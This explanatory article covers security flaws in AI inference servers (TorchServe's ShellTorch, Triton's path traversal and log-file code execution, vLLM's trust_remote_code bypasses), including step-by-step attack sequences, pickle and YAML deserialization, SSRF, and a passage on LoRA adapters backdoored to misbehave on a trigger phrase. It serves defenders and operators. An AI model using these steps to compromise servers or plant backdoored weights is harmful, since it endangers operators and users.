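# Security Flaws in AI Inference Servers: TorchServe, Triton, vLLM and Their Relatives

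## What an inference server does and where attackers can reach it

An inference server is a program that keeps a trained AI model loaded in memory and answers requests to it over a network. A chatbot or fraud detector usually sends the user's input to an inference server and gets the model's output back, instead of containing its own model. This mainly saves money, because large models need expensive graphics processors (GPUs), and a shared server can run many people's requests on the same GPUs at once. For language models, developers often call the program an inference engine.

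An inference server also has the same kinds of flaws as other network software. Since 2023, security researchers have shown how to take over TorchServe (through a set of flaws known as ShellTorch), NVIDIA's Triton (through a 2025 chain of flaws that began with an error message) and several language-model engines whose developers had copied the same unsafe messaging code (ShadowMQ). Most of these attacks exploit the code around the model rather than the model's behavior.

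### The path of a request

vLLM, a popular engine for language models, makes a good example because its developers document its parts in some detail. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a request first reaches the API server process, which handles HTTP, the protocol of the web. This process cuts the prompt into tokens, the numbered word fragments that the model works with. If the prompt includes a picture, a sound recording or a video, the same process loads and decodes that too. The user may have sent the file itself or only a link, in which case the server downloads it.

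The API server then uses ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to pass the request to a second process, the engine core. The engine core runs the scheduler, a loop that decides at each step which users' requests the GPUs will compute together. It also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read. Worker processes, one per GPU, load model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and run the input through them. The server turns the resulting token numbers into text and streams it to the user. If the user's application has given the model tools, such as a search function, the server also finds any tool call in the text and converts it into structured data. The parser that does this reads text that a user can influence through the prompt.

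A machine with four GPUs typically runs six such processes. A machine with eight GPUs and four copies of a model runs 17. At every link between these processes, one program reads bytes that another sent. When a model is too large for one machine, the links cross a network.

According to NVIDIA's *Triton Architecture*, Triton receives requests over HTTP or gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs, and sends them to a separate scheduler for each model. The scheduler passes them to a backend, a plug-in that runs models from one framework. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, explains that Triton's Python backend receives requests in a component written in C++ and runs the model's code in a separate process.

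### The six servers

TorchServe is a general-purpose server for models built with PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. Amazon and Meta ran the project together. The server is a Java program, and Python code handles each model. PyTorch's developers state that they plan no further updates, bug fixes or security patches, and the repository has been read-only since August 7, 2025. The old releases remain available, but any newly discovered flaw will probably stay unpatched in every copy still running.

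Triton is NVIDIA's open-source equivalent. It serves models from almost any framework, on GPUs or ordinary processors, and its core is C++.

The other four are built for language models. vLLM came out of UC Berkeley, and *Bench360* (2025), a benchmark of such engines, lists the university as vLLM's maintainer. vLLM is mostly Python with compiled code for the GPU, and in 2026 its developers added an experimental front end in Rust. For *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for Python projects that use any of five language-model frameworks. vLLM ranked first in both popularity and adoption. Their count covers published code, so it leaves out companies' private use.

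The non-profit LMSYS hosts SGLang, a production server also written mainly in Python. SGLang's developers say it runs on more than 400,000 GPUs worldwide. TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's library for running language models fast on NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA's *TensorRT LLM* page describes a Python interface over Python and C++ runtimes. The library can also run inside Triton. LMDeploy, from the Chinese open-source projects InternLM and OpenMMLab, is a Python library that compresses and serves models. It has two engines, one written in C++ and CUDA (NVIDIA's language for GPU code) and the other purely in Python.

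The language an engine is written in affects which flaws it can have. Python code can load data unsafely with pickle, and C and C++ code can have buffer overflows. An engine that mixes these languages can have both flaws.

### The inference API

Attackers can get data into an inference server in four ways: through the inference API, the management API, the internal sockets and the model files. These differ mainly in who is supposed to use them.

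The inference API is the interface for sending inputs and receiving predictions. Users are supposed to reach it, directly or through an application, so an attacker can exploit a flaw in it without breaking in. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested how much harm a user can do with well-formed requests alone. Their program sent vLLM and SGLang many overlapping requests, varied the timing, and checked for crashes, delays and corrupted answers. They reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers have confirmed 10. One kind of request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for a first token, then stalled them completely. In another case, one user's answer contained a value from another user's request. The runs lasted eight hours and used a small model, so I would not treat 15 as close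 to a full count.

Input decoding gives attackers more room, since the server has to interpret whatever file or link the user supplies. If a request contains the web address of an image, the server downloads the image. An attacker can instead supply an address on the operator's private network. A firewall would stop the attacker from opening that address directly, but it does not stop the server, which is already inside the network. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). On a cloud machine, the obvious target is the instance metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, which programs on that machine can query and which can hand out temporary cloud credentials. vLLM's *Security* guide warns of this attack and advises operators to set a list of permitted domains. The attacker's gain depends on how much of the fetched content the server returns. If it returns none, the attacker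 may learn only that something answered at that address.

The other danger in decoding is the buffer overflow. A C or C++ program copies data into a buffer, a block of memory of a set size. If the program fails to check the length, data that is too long overwrites the memory after the buffer. That memory sometimes holds the address of the code the program will run next, so an attacker who controls the overflow can replace the address and redirect the program. Python checks such lengths itself, but Python engines rely on compiled libraries to decode images, audio and video.

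To steer the program, the attacker has to know where useful code sits in memory. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes this hard by placing the program's parts at random addresses when it starts, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. ASLR is much weaker once an address leaks, for instance in an error message. The parts of a library are at fixed distances from one another, so one known address can reveal where the rest of that library is.

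### The management API

Operators use the management API to load, remove and configure models, and ordinary users have no reason to use it. TorchServe puts it on port 8081, separate from inference on 8080 and metrics on 8082. Triton exposes its management calls over the same protocols as inference, but by default it loads its models at startup and refuses later changes. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* assumes that a gateway in front of Triton lets through only trusted, validated requests. vLLM has control calls on the same HTTP server as inference, and its API key does not protect all of them.

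Whether a stranger can reach any of these ports depends first on binding, the choice of network address on which a program listens. A program bound to 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine. A program bound to 0.0.0.0 listens on all of the machine's network interfaces, though a firewall or private network may still block access from the internet. Inside a container (packaged software with its own isolated network), 127.0.0.1 refers to the container alone, so a server that outside programs must reach normally binds to 0.0.0.0, and the operator's port settings determine who can connect. The security company Oligo found that TorchServe's documentation listed 127.0.0.1 as the address for the management port, while the supplied configuration used 0.0.0.0.

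### Internal sockets and pickle

Internal sockets are meant only for traffic between a server's own processes and machines, so their designers have often left out passwords and encryption. vLLM's developers call all traffic between machines in a multi-machine deployment "insecure by default" and tell operators to isolate the network. Even on a single machine, vLLM uses a PyTorch component that can open a port on every network interface. The PyTorch team intends this behavior, and PyTorch's communication code omits authorization for speed.

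An open socket becomes far more serious when the program behind it reads messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for turning objects into bytes and back. A format such as JSON only describes data. A pickle is closer to a small program, which Python executes in order to rebuild the object:

1. The reader takes the bytes one instruction at a time. Most instructions are harmless, such as storing a number or collecting items into a list.
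2. Some objects need more than plain values, so one instruction looks up a Python function by its name, and another calls that function with arguments that are also in the bytes. A numerical array, for example, comes back through a function in its own library.
3. An attacker writes bytes that name a different function, one that runs operating-system commands, and supplies a command as the argument.
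4. Python makes the call while it is still reading. If the program then checks what kind of object it received, the check comes too late.

Pickle is designed to behave this way. The mistake is using it to load data from untrusted sources. If a server unpickles data from a reachable socket, anyone who can connect can run commands of their choice on that machine, which is called remote code execution (RCE).

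### Model files

Model files should come only from the operator or a supplier the operator trusts, because they can often run code. PyTorch's traditional weight files use pickle, so loading one without restrictions can run code hidden in it. Other models include code openly. A TorchServe archive contains a Python file that processes each request, and some Triton backends execute code from the model folder. NVIDIA states that Triton does not sandbox this code, which can use any files, credentials and network connections available to its process. vLLM's cache folders carry a similar risk, because the engine loads their contents without verifying them and some of the formats can run code.

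An attacker can publish a poisoned model and wait for someone to load it, which requires no network connection to the server. If the server's management API is open, the attacker can use it to load the model themselves.

### What a CVE and a CVSS score tell

A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. A typical record, OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), describes a way around vLLM's API key that worked from version 0.3.0 until the developers fixed it in 0.22.0. An operator can check whether the installed version falls in that range. The identifier alone doesn't show how many vulnerable servers are online or whether anyone has attacked them. Software without CVEs isn't necessarily safe either. Only two of the flaws that Zhao and colleagues reported had CVEs when they published, with further requests pending, and behavior that developers regard as intended may never get one.

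The CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Whoever assigns it answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly the flaw damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Different organizations can answer differently, so one flaw may have several published scores. The usual base score also doesn't account for how the software is used in a particular installation. Oligo cites a 9.9 for one of the ShellTorch flaws, but that score belongs to SnakeYAML, a Java library for reading configuration files. The library does little harm in a program that never gives it files from untrusted sources, but TorchServe did give it such files.

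### What an attacker gains

An attacker with RCE has the permissions of the server process. Wiz lists four consequences of a takeover of Triton: theft of the model, exposure of users' data, manipulated answers and a base for attacks on other systems. Wiz sells security products and was describing what could happen, not an attack it had observed, but the list fits how these servers work. The server keeps the model's weights in memory or on disk. Their theft matters a lot if a company paid to train the model, but little if anyone can download it. Prompts and outputs have to be readable inside the server, even if they were encrypted in transit. An attacker who controls the process can also change the answers, and users would have no obvious way to notice.

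Inference servers often hold tokens for downloading models and keys for cloud storage, and these credentials may be worth more to an attacker than the model. When vLLM spreads work over several machines with Ray, a system for distributed computing, one of vLLM's executors by default copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers, including any keys an operator has put there. vLLM's developers treat the whole Ray cluster as a single zone of trust, since anyone who can connect to it can run code on every machine.

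## ShellTorch: how an open management port gave control of TorchServe

ShellTorch is Oligo's name for a group of flaws in TorchServe that its researchers reported in July 2023 to Amazon and Meta, the companies behind the software. Anyone who could connect to a server's management port could run code on the server by making it load a model they had written, without needing a password or tricking a user. Because the management API is meant to load models, people later disagreed about which parts of the attack were flaws.

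On October 3, 2023, Oligo Security disclosed three problems in TorchServe: an open port, an unrestricted download and an unsafe file parser. A longer technical account added a flaw in how TorchServe unpacked archives.

### The open management port

The researchers installed TorchServe by following the official guide, using the default settings and one of the project's sample models. The server listened on every network interface, on management port 8081 as well as the ports for inference and metrics. The supplied configuration file did not match the documented address, 127.0.0.1. The start script in TorchServe's image for Docker, a widely used container software, printed 127.0.0.1:8081 on the screen because a developer had typed that address into the message. Operators would therefore have seen the wrong address in both the manual and the startup message.

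Operators running TorchServe in a container could still have blocked outside access through their port settings, but the standard command for starting the container also exposed the management port.

The API behind that port had no authentication. A caller could list the loaded models, change a model's default version, or remove a model, which would stop the service that depended on it. To take over the machine, an attacker had to use the call that registers a new model.

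### Models from any web address

An operator who registers a model tells TorchServe where to find it. The model is usually in a local folder called the model store, but TorchServe can also download it from a URL. The developers intended this feature mainly for models in Amazon's S3 cloud storage. TorchServe accepts only URLs that match a pattern listed in the `allowed_urls` setting.

By default, the patterns matched any HTTP or HTTPS address and any file on the local disk, according to *Note d'Information No. 2023/VULN369* (2023), in which CERT-Renater, the French research network's security team, copied the maintainers' advisories. Anyone who reached port 8081 could therefore make the server download an archive from their own machine and write it to the model store. This flaw is CVE-2023-43654.

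The maintainers classed the flaw as SSRF, although the request can go out to a machine the attacker runs, and the danger comes from the file the server downloads. Operators had little reason to look for `allowed_urls`, the setting that would have prevented this, because TorchServe's documentation listed it among the options for performance tuning.

### From a download to running code

Oligo found two ways to turn the download into control of the server. The simpler one uses nothing but TorchServe's normal features. To serve a model, TorchServe has to execute the Python file in its archive, called the handler, so the attack goes as follows:

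1. The attacker puts commands of their own into a handler, packs it into an archive and places the archive on a web server.
2. The attacker asks the management API to register a model from that address.
3. TorchServe compares the address with `allowed_urls`, finds a match and downloads the archive.
4. A worker process loads the handler, and the attacker's Python code runs with the permissions of that process.

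No parser fails in this sequence and no memory overflows. TorchServe treats the hostile archive exactly as it treats an honest one.

The security consultancy Kroll (2024) later tried a close variant on its own installation. Its researchers added a command to the Python file that defines the structure of SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition model. TorchServe registered the altered model and ran the command. The model still ranked "tabby" first for a photograph of a kitten, so an operator who tested only its answers would not have noticed the change. Kroll also got code to run by hiding it in the model's weights, which PyTorch had saved with pickle. Hostile code can therefore be in several places in an archive, and a check of the handler alone would miss some of them.

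The other way in is through the parser for workflow files. A TorchServe workflow chains several models so that one model's output becomes the next one's input. A file in YAML, a common format for settings, lists the models and their order. TorchServe read this file with SnakeYAML, the Java library mentioned earlier.

A YAML file usually holds plain values such as numbers, names and lists, but it can also name a Java class, and the parser may then build an object of that class. The SnakeYAML library offered a restricted mode, `SafeConstructor`, for files from untrusted sources, but TorchServe's developers had used the ordinary mode, which builds whatever the file names. An attacker could pick a class that fetches more Java code from a web address when Java creates an object of that class. This is unsafe deserialization, in which a program turns bytes back into objects and the bytes can determine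 which code runs. As with pickle, the attacker's code runs while the program is still reading the file.

Oligo found three functions in TorchServe that read YAML this way and focused on the one that opens a workflow's specification during registration. The flaw, CVE-2022-1471, is in SnakeYAML itself, and TorchServe was using version 1.31 of that library.

An attacker with access to an open management port did not need the YAML flaw, since the handler was enough. The flaw mattered to operators who inspected the Python code in an archive but assumed the settings file was harmless. Oligo uploaded a model with a malicious YAML file to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found that the site did not scan the file. An operator with a closed port could have downloaded such a model and registered it themselves.

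### Files outside the model folder

The fourth flaw is a ZipSlip vulnerability. TorchServe's archives are compressed folders, and each file inside has a path that determines where it is unpacked. Two dots in a path mean "one folder up". TorchServe did not check whether the final location was still inside the model's folder, so a crafted archive could place a file anywhere the server process had permission to write. If it overwrote a Python file that a program later loaded, the attacker's code would run.

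ZipSlip adds less than it may seem to for someone who can already register an archive, since TorchServe will run the archive's handler anyway. Its main use is probably to leave code outside the model's folder, where it can remain after the operator removes the model. The maintainers' advisory, which appears in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1972*, also warns that the flaw could help attackers hide harmful code in public models. MITRE's *TorchServe ZipSlip* (2023), the official CVE record, gives the flaw a score of 5.3, based on low damage to integrity and none to confidentiality. That score fits writing a stray file but doesn't account for what happens if the file is a program.

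### How many servers were exposed

TorchServe's management API answers an empty request with a distinctive error, code 405 and a message to consult the API document. Oligo's researchers searched for this exact reply in Censys, a search engine for machines on the internet, and found thousands of instances. They also ran what they called a simple IP scanner and reported tens of thousands of addresses that were "completely exposed to the attack". According to Oligo, some belonged to Fortune 500 companies and national governments.

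The Censys figure is easier to assess because Oligo published the query. Oligo did not give the ports, the request or the date for its own scan. The larger number also counts addresses, and one server can have several. Oligo did not explain how it matched addresses to owners, which can be difficult when a company rents its machines to others.

Neither count establishes that the attack would have worked on every machine. The error message shows that a server runs TorchServe, but not its version or `allowed_urls` setting. PyTorch's *Model API Control*, a later page of documentation, shows the same message coming from a server that has refused to register a model. Servers began refusing by default only in 2024, so this can't have inflated the 2023 figures, but anyone repeating the search today would need a better test. Both searches also missed TorchServe servers on companies' internal networks,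 which weren't visible from the internet but were open to any intruder who had already got in.

Oligo also wrote that it was "able to compromise TorchServe servers around the world". In support, it published a demonstration on Docker images and the two scans, but it named no outside server on which it had run code. Oligo's accounts and the maintainers' advisories don't describe any attacks by others. The security vendor SonicWall cites an EPSS value of 92.37 percent and takes this to mean that exploitation is highly probable. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the following 30 days and doesn't record past attacks.

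### Disclosure and the August patch

Oligo's timeline runs from the first report to the public announcement, a little over ten weeks later.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Oligo reports the flaws to the maintainers at Amazon and Meta |
| August 1 | Amazon responds |
| August 7 | Oligo sends its full report |
| August 8 | The developers fix the SnakeYAML flaw in the development version |
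| August 12 | The maintainers acknowledge the issue |
| August 28 | TorchServe 0.8.2 comes out |
| September 12 | Amazon updates its ready-made TorchServe images |
| September 28 | CVE-2023-43654 becomes public |
| October 2 | Meta changes the default management address; Amazon publishes an advisory |
| October 3 | Google publishes an advisory; Oligo announces ShellTorch |

Version 0.8.2 contained two relevant changes, according to release notes reproduced by Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages. It upgraded to version 2 of SnakeYAML, which closed the parser route, and it added a warning for operators who left `allowed_urls` at its default. The server still accepted any address after printing the warning, so a stranger who could reach port 8081 could still register an archive with a hostile handler. ZipSlip also remained open until version 0.9.0, whose release notes date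 from mid-October 2023 (PyTorch, *TorchServe v0.9.0 Release Notes*). That version checks the paths in an archive before unpacking it.

Operators got contradictory advice about 0.8.2. AWS's *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023) said that the version "resolves these issues". It also attributed both CVEs to the old SnakeYAML, which is wrong for the open download. Two days later, Singapore's cybersecurity agency warned in *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* (2023) that the update "does not resolve CVE-2023-43654" and told operators to restrict the port and the permitted domains themselves. In SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies*, Meta's spokesperson said that the August patches had made the exploit chain "moot". SecurityWeek then reworded its article to say that 0.8.2 fixed every flaw. Singapore's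 agency was right about the open download. Meta's statement is true of the parser route but not of the handler.

The confusion reached companies with large security teams. In October 2023, Intel was preparing its own response, and Monroe asked in *ShellTorch Patch Availability*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, when a new release would come. He pointed out that 0.8.2 only warned about the SSRF flaw, and Intel did not want to patch twice. A TorchServe developer replied that 0.8.2 had patched all the major issues and that the team had since added the missing documentation. The manual and examples now used 127.0.0.1 instead of 0.0.0.0, and the Docker examples made the container's ports reachable only from the host machine.

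These changes are probably what Oligo's timeline lists as Meta's October 2 fix. They would have helped people setting up a new server from the examples, but they did not protect a server already running with the old configuration file, whatever version of TorchServe it used. Oligo's co-founder Gal Elbaz was more optimistic in Dark Reading's *Critical 'ShellTorch' Flaws Light Up Open Source AI Users, Like Google*, saying that an October 3 update had "dramatically reduced the exposure". Neither of Oligo's two accounts includes a later scan to confirm this.

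### The Metasploit module

Amazon and Meta had asked Oligo to hold back technical details so that operators had time to update, but the delay was short. *PyTorch Model Server Registration and Deserialization RCE* (Levcovich, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) lists October 12, nine days after the announcement, as the creation date of a module for Metasploit, a free toolkit that security testers and attackers use to run ready-made exploits. The module let someone who had never studied TorchServe attack it by filling in a few options.

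Rapid7's *Metasploit Weekly Wrap-Up* (2023) explains that the module combines three of the flaws. It connects to the open management interface, registers an archive from a server the attacker controls, and relies on SnakeYAML to load a Java class when TorchServe reads the YAML file inside. The last step depends on the parser that the developers had replaced in August, so the module should fail against 0.8.2. An operator who saw it fail on an updated server could easily conclude, wrongly, that the server was safe, since the handler route doesn't need SnakeYAML.

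### A bug or the operator's choice

The maintainers held that TorchServe lets users load a model from any address, and that users are responsible for setting `allowed_urls`. On this view, the missing restriction is a feature that some operators fail to configure, and a warning is a reasonable response. NVD's *CVE-2023-43654 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, carries the same text and then adds, "There are no known workarounds for this issue". That seems to contradict the rest of the entry, because setting `allowed_urls` is a workaround. Oligo's announcement recommends setting it and binding the management port to 127.0.0.1.

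Kroll, which also sells security services, largely agreed with the maintainers. Its researchers found the remote code execution and the lack of authentication "hard to classify" as vulnerabilities, because TorchServe was designed to work that way. They thought any server that loads new models through an API has a similar problem. They also suggested that the designers may have left out authentication because checking a credential on every request might slow down predictions. But Kroll's account also explains why relying on 127.0.0.1 was fragile. Models need expensive hardware, so the application that uses the model often runs on a different machine, and its developers have to open the server to the network so the application can reach it.

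The maintainers' argument would be stronger if operators had known what they were responsible for. A server that downloads and runs any model is defensible when only its owner can control it. According to TorchServe's documentation, only the owner could, but the configuration file left the management port open to others. Operators who had read the documentation carefully would have had no reason to restrict `allowed_urls`, since they believed nobody else could reach the port.

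The same disagreement shows up in the three severity scores that different organizations published for CVE-2023-43654. The maintainers gave the lowest, according to CERT-Renater's copy of their advisory. The other two are in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-553* (2026), an entry from a database of flaws in Python packages, and OSV's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023), which reproduces the CVE record that GitHub issued.

| Record | Score | Scope | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
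|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' advisory | 7.2 | Changed | Low | Low | None |
| Python package database | 9.8 | Unchanged | High | High | High |
| CVE record | 10.0 | Changed | High | High | High |

All three scorers agree that the attack is easy, since it works over a network, is not complex, and needs neither an account nor a user's cooperation. The CVSS formula turns these answers into an exploitability value of about 3.9. The scorers differ over the damage. The "Scope" metric records whether the harm can reach things outside the vulnerable program's authority. If it can, the formula adds the values for impact and exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and caps the result at 10. The maintainers' answers give an impact of about 2.7, and 1.08 × (2.7 + 3.9) rounds up to 7.2. High damage in all three categories raises the impact to about 6.0, and the score reaches the cap of 10.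 With the same damage ratings but unchanged scope, the formula has no multiplier, and an impact of 5.9 plus 3.9 gives 9.8.

Scope therefore accounts for only 0.2 points of the spread. Most of the spread depends on whether the scorer considers only the download or also the code that TorchServe will then run. The maintainers apparently considered only the download, since their advisory mentions web requests and files written to disk. They gave the SnakeYAML flaw 9.9 because it could let outsiders execute code. But on a server with an open port, both flaws lead to code execution, and the download flaw takes fewer steps. The higher scores for the download flaw describe that server better, but they exaggerate the danger for an operator who had closed the port.

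### TorchServe's later defaults

Operators who followed Oligo's 2023 advice relied on two protections, a closed management port and a restricted `allowed_urls`. In 2024 Kroll found a flaw in each. AWS announced both flaws on July 18 in *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024), which lists versions 0.3.0 to 0.10.0 as affected.

One vulnerability, CVE-2024-35199, involved ports that the earlier advice had not covered. TorchServe also accepts inference and management calls over gRPC, on ports 7070 and 7071 respectively. When an operator started TorchServe directly, without Docker, both ports listened on every network interface. Setting the HTTP management address to 127.0.0.1 closed port 8081 to other machines but left the gRPC management API open on port 7071. Kroll confirmed that it could send registration requests to that port.

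The other flaw, CVE-2024-35198, let an attacker bypass `allowed_urls` in two requests. If an operator allowed models only from one local folder, the attacker could request a path that began in that folder and then used `..` to leave it. TorchServe returned an error, but only after copying the file into its model store. The attacker could then request the file by name alone. TorchServe found it in the model store, which it trusted, and did not check it against `allowed_urls` because the request contained no URL. NVD's *CVE-2024-35198 Detail* describes the same sequence. TorchServe's developers fixed both flaws in version 0.11.0.

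Version 0.11.1, released in July 2024, changed the defaults that had made ShellTorch possible. According to the release notes, every HTTP and gRPC request must now include a secret token by default. TorchServe also no longer allows models to be registered or deleted while it is running, unless the operator changes the default, and at startup it loads only the models the operator has named. One reason the developers gave was that a user might upload malicious code in the form of a model, which is the handler attack.

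When TorchServe starts, it writes its tokens to a file in the current folder. According to PyTorch, management and inference have separate tokens with expiry times, so an application that only needs predictions doesn't need the management token. An operator can turn the tokens off with one line in the configuration file, and can turn model registration back on just as easily. Doing both and opening the management port would recreate most of the 2023 situation.

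It is less clear whether the developers restricted `allowed_urls` by default. Kroll reported that 0.11.1 blocks remote models until the operator sets the list. The release notes mention no such change, and PyTorch's *Security Policy*, which names 0.11.1 as the supported version, still warns that TorchServe accepts models from all URLs by default. The developers' documents are the better evidence, so an operator who re-enables registration should assume that the default allows all URLs. According to the same policy, running TorchServe in a container does not guarantee isolation from an untrusted archive.

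## Model-loading endpoints that run code by design in Triton, vLLM and SGLang

Other inference servers besides TorchServe also run code when someone loads a model. Many model formats include code, so anyone allowed to load a model can in practice run a program on the server. NVIDIA and vLLM's developers accept this and tell operators to let only people they trust load models. That advice suits some installations, but several flaws since 2023 gave the same ability to people the operator had not chosen to trust.

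### Which parts of a model run

A published language model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, a vocabulary, a template for laying out conversations and sometimes Python code. The format determines which of these can run code.

| What the operator loads | Part that can run code | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Triton model for the Python backend | The Python file that defines the model | When Triton loads the model, and again for each request |
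| Hugging Face repository | A Python module that the configuration file points to | While the engine works out what kind of model it has |
| GGUF file | The chat template stored beside the weights | When the server lays out the text of a request |
| PyTorch weights in a `.bin` file | Pickle instructions | While the server reads the weights |
| Safetensors weights | None | |

Model authors include this code for ordinary reasons. A new model may have a structure that existing libraries don't support, so its authors supply a Python module that defines it. Chat models require a conversation in a particular layout, with markers between the turns, and the template produces that layout.

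Safetensors is a file format that stores only numbers with their names and shapes, so reading it doesn't run any code. It solves the pickle problem but doesn't address the other entries in the table. A repository can contain both safetensors weights and a malicious Python module, and an operator who checks only the format of the weights will miss the module.

Weights can also do harm without any code. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes this risk in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that a server layers over a base model to change its behavior. An adapter is typically one or two percent of the model's size and usually comes as a safetensors file. People share adapters on Hugging Face, attach them to proposed code changes and copy them into container images, and according to Red Hat nobody scans or signs them as they would a program. A scan for hidden code won't detect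 an adapter trained to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, because the adapter contains no code. Red Hat's article promotes its own product as the remedy, but code scans have the same limit with any format that stores only weights.

### Triton's model-control modes

Triton keeps its models in a folder called the model repository. The operator chooses one of three model control modes at startup, and NVIDIA's *Model Management* explains what each allows.

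In `none` mode, the default, Triton ignores changes to the model folder after startup and returns an error for any request to load or unload a model.

In `explicit` mode, Triton starts with only the models the operator lists, or with none. Callers can then load and unload models through the API, and a load request can include a new configuration for the model. If a hostile model is already in the repository, a caller only has to send a load request for it.

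In `poll` mode, Triton checks the folder at intervals and loads whatever has changed. Load requests through the API fail, as they do in `none`, so the people who can run code are those who can write to the folder. They may be a different group from those who can send API requests, such as everyone with access to a shared storage bucket. NVIDIA recommends against `poll` in production, but it cites reliability, because Triton may read a model while someone is still copying it.

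NVIDIA's deployment guide warns that dynamic updates, whether through the API or through polling, "can lead to arbitrary code execution". It gives the same warning about the folders for backends, caches and repository agents, since Triton loads compiled libraries from them. Operators who need dynamic updates can require a shared secret for chosen groups of calls. PyTriton, NVIDIA's Python wrapper for Triton, offers a similar access token that can protect model management and logging.

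Triton's default is therefore much safer than TorchServe's was in 2023, but two flaws let callers do more than the feature they were using should have allowed.

### File access through Triton's operator features

CVE-2023-31036 affected servers in `explicit` mode. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-31036* (2024), an attacker could use the load call for a relative path traversal, the weakness behind TorchServe's ZipSlip flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2023-31036* (2024) lists every version before 2.40 as affected. The score of 8.8 assumes the attacker has a low-level account. Triton has no accounts of its own, so anyone who could reach the port of an affected server without a gateway or a shared secret could have exploited the flaw. Version 2.40 fixed the traversal, but a caller in `explicit` mode can still load models that contain code.

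The other flaw, CVE-2024-0087, had nothing to do with models. Triton lets callers adjust its logging while it runs, and one of the settings was the file in which it writes its log. Lawliet and Peng's *Preauth RCE on NVIDIA Triton Server* shows how the two researchers turned that setting into code execution:

1. The attacker asks Triton to write its log to a file of the attacker's choice, anywhere on the machine. A good target is a script that runs whenever an administrator opens a command line.
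2. Triton accepts the path. If the file already exists, it adds new log lines at the end.
3. The attacker sends another request containing text that the command line would treat as an instruction. Triton records the request, so the text ends up in the script.
4. The next time someone runs the script, the attacker's instruction runs too.

The attack never loads a model, so leaving Triton in `none` mode should not have prevented it. The account Triton ran under mattered more. Lawliet and Peng wrote to a file owned by root, the administrator account, so Triton must have been running as root. NVIDIA's containers include a user with fewer rights, but the operator has to select it when starting the container. If Triton had run as that user, an attacker could have changed only files that user was allowed to write.

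MITRE's *CVE-2024-0087* (2024) lists versions 22.09 to 24.03 as affected. These are NVIDIA's container versions, named after the year and month, so they can't be compared directly with the version number 2.40 given for the earlier flaw. The security vendor Protect AI (2024) gives 24.04 as the patched version. In June 2024 NVIDIA disclosed a related problem with the contents of the log. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0095* (2024) describes how a user could inject forged log entries and executable commands.

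The scores for the logging flaw assume different attackers. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-0087* lists 9.0 and an attacker with high privileges, which fits an operator abusing a setting. vuln.today's *Triton Inference Server CVE-2024-0087* (2024) gives NVD's score as 8.8, for an attacker with low privileges. (The 9.0 is higher, even though the attacker needs more privileges, because it assumes that the damage spreads beyond Triton.) Lawliet and Peng call the attack "preauth", meaning that it works before any login. If the attacker needs no privileges and NVD's other inputs stay the same, the scoring formula gives 9.8. "Preauth" is the accurate description for a Triton server with an open port and no added access control, but behind a well-configured gateway the caller would be an operator.

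Exploit Intel also reproduces an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists no known exploitation of the flaw.

### vLLM's trust switch and three ways around it

vLLM loads most models from Hugging Face repositories, and here the danger comes from the author of the model. The configuration file in a repository can have an `auto_map` entry, which names a Python class and the file that contains it. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download that file, import it and use the class. Importing a Python file runs it.

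The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether vLLM runs code supplied with a model. It is off by default, and an operator who leaves it off expects vLLM to reject a model that needs its own code. In three cases, vLLM ran the code even though the setting was off.

CVE-2025-66448 was in the configuration class for one family of NVIDIA vision-language models. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026), the class read the `auto_map` entry for the model's vision component, then fetched and ran the code without checking the setting. The entry could also point to a different repository, so an attacker could publish a harmless-looking model with no Python in it whose configuration led to hostile code elsewhere. Inspecting every file in the published model would not have revealed that code.

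CVE-2026-22807 was broader because it was in the general code vLLM uses to identify the type of model it is loading. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) explains that vLLM passed every `auto_map` entry to a Transformers function that executes the module, whatever the value of `trust_remote_code`. This happened at startup, before the server had handled any requests. The attacker needed only some influence over the repository or local folder from which the operator loaded the model, not access to the API, so a firewall on the server's ports would not have stopped the code from running. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) links to ten Red Hat security updates for the flaw, so operators who got vLLM as part of a larger product also had to patch.

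The third flaw, CVE-2026-27893, was simpler than the others. vLLM's developers had hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` in the files for two models, which overrode the operator's setting. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that both earlier fixes were already in place but had no effect on these lines. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes what appears to be the same flaw under another identifier and says it mainly affects servers loading NemotronVL or Kimi K2.5 models.

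| Flaw | Where vLLM bypassed the setting | Fixed in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | Configuration class for one model family | 0.11.1 | 7.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | General model lookup at startup | 0.14.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | Two model files with the setting fixed to "true" | 0.18.0 | 8.8 |

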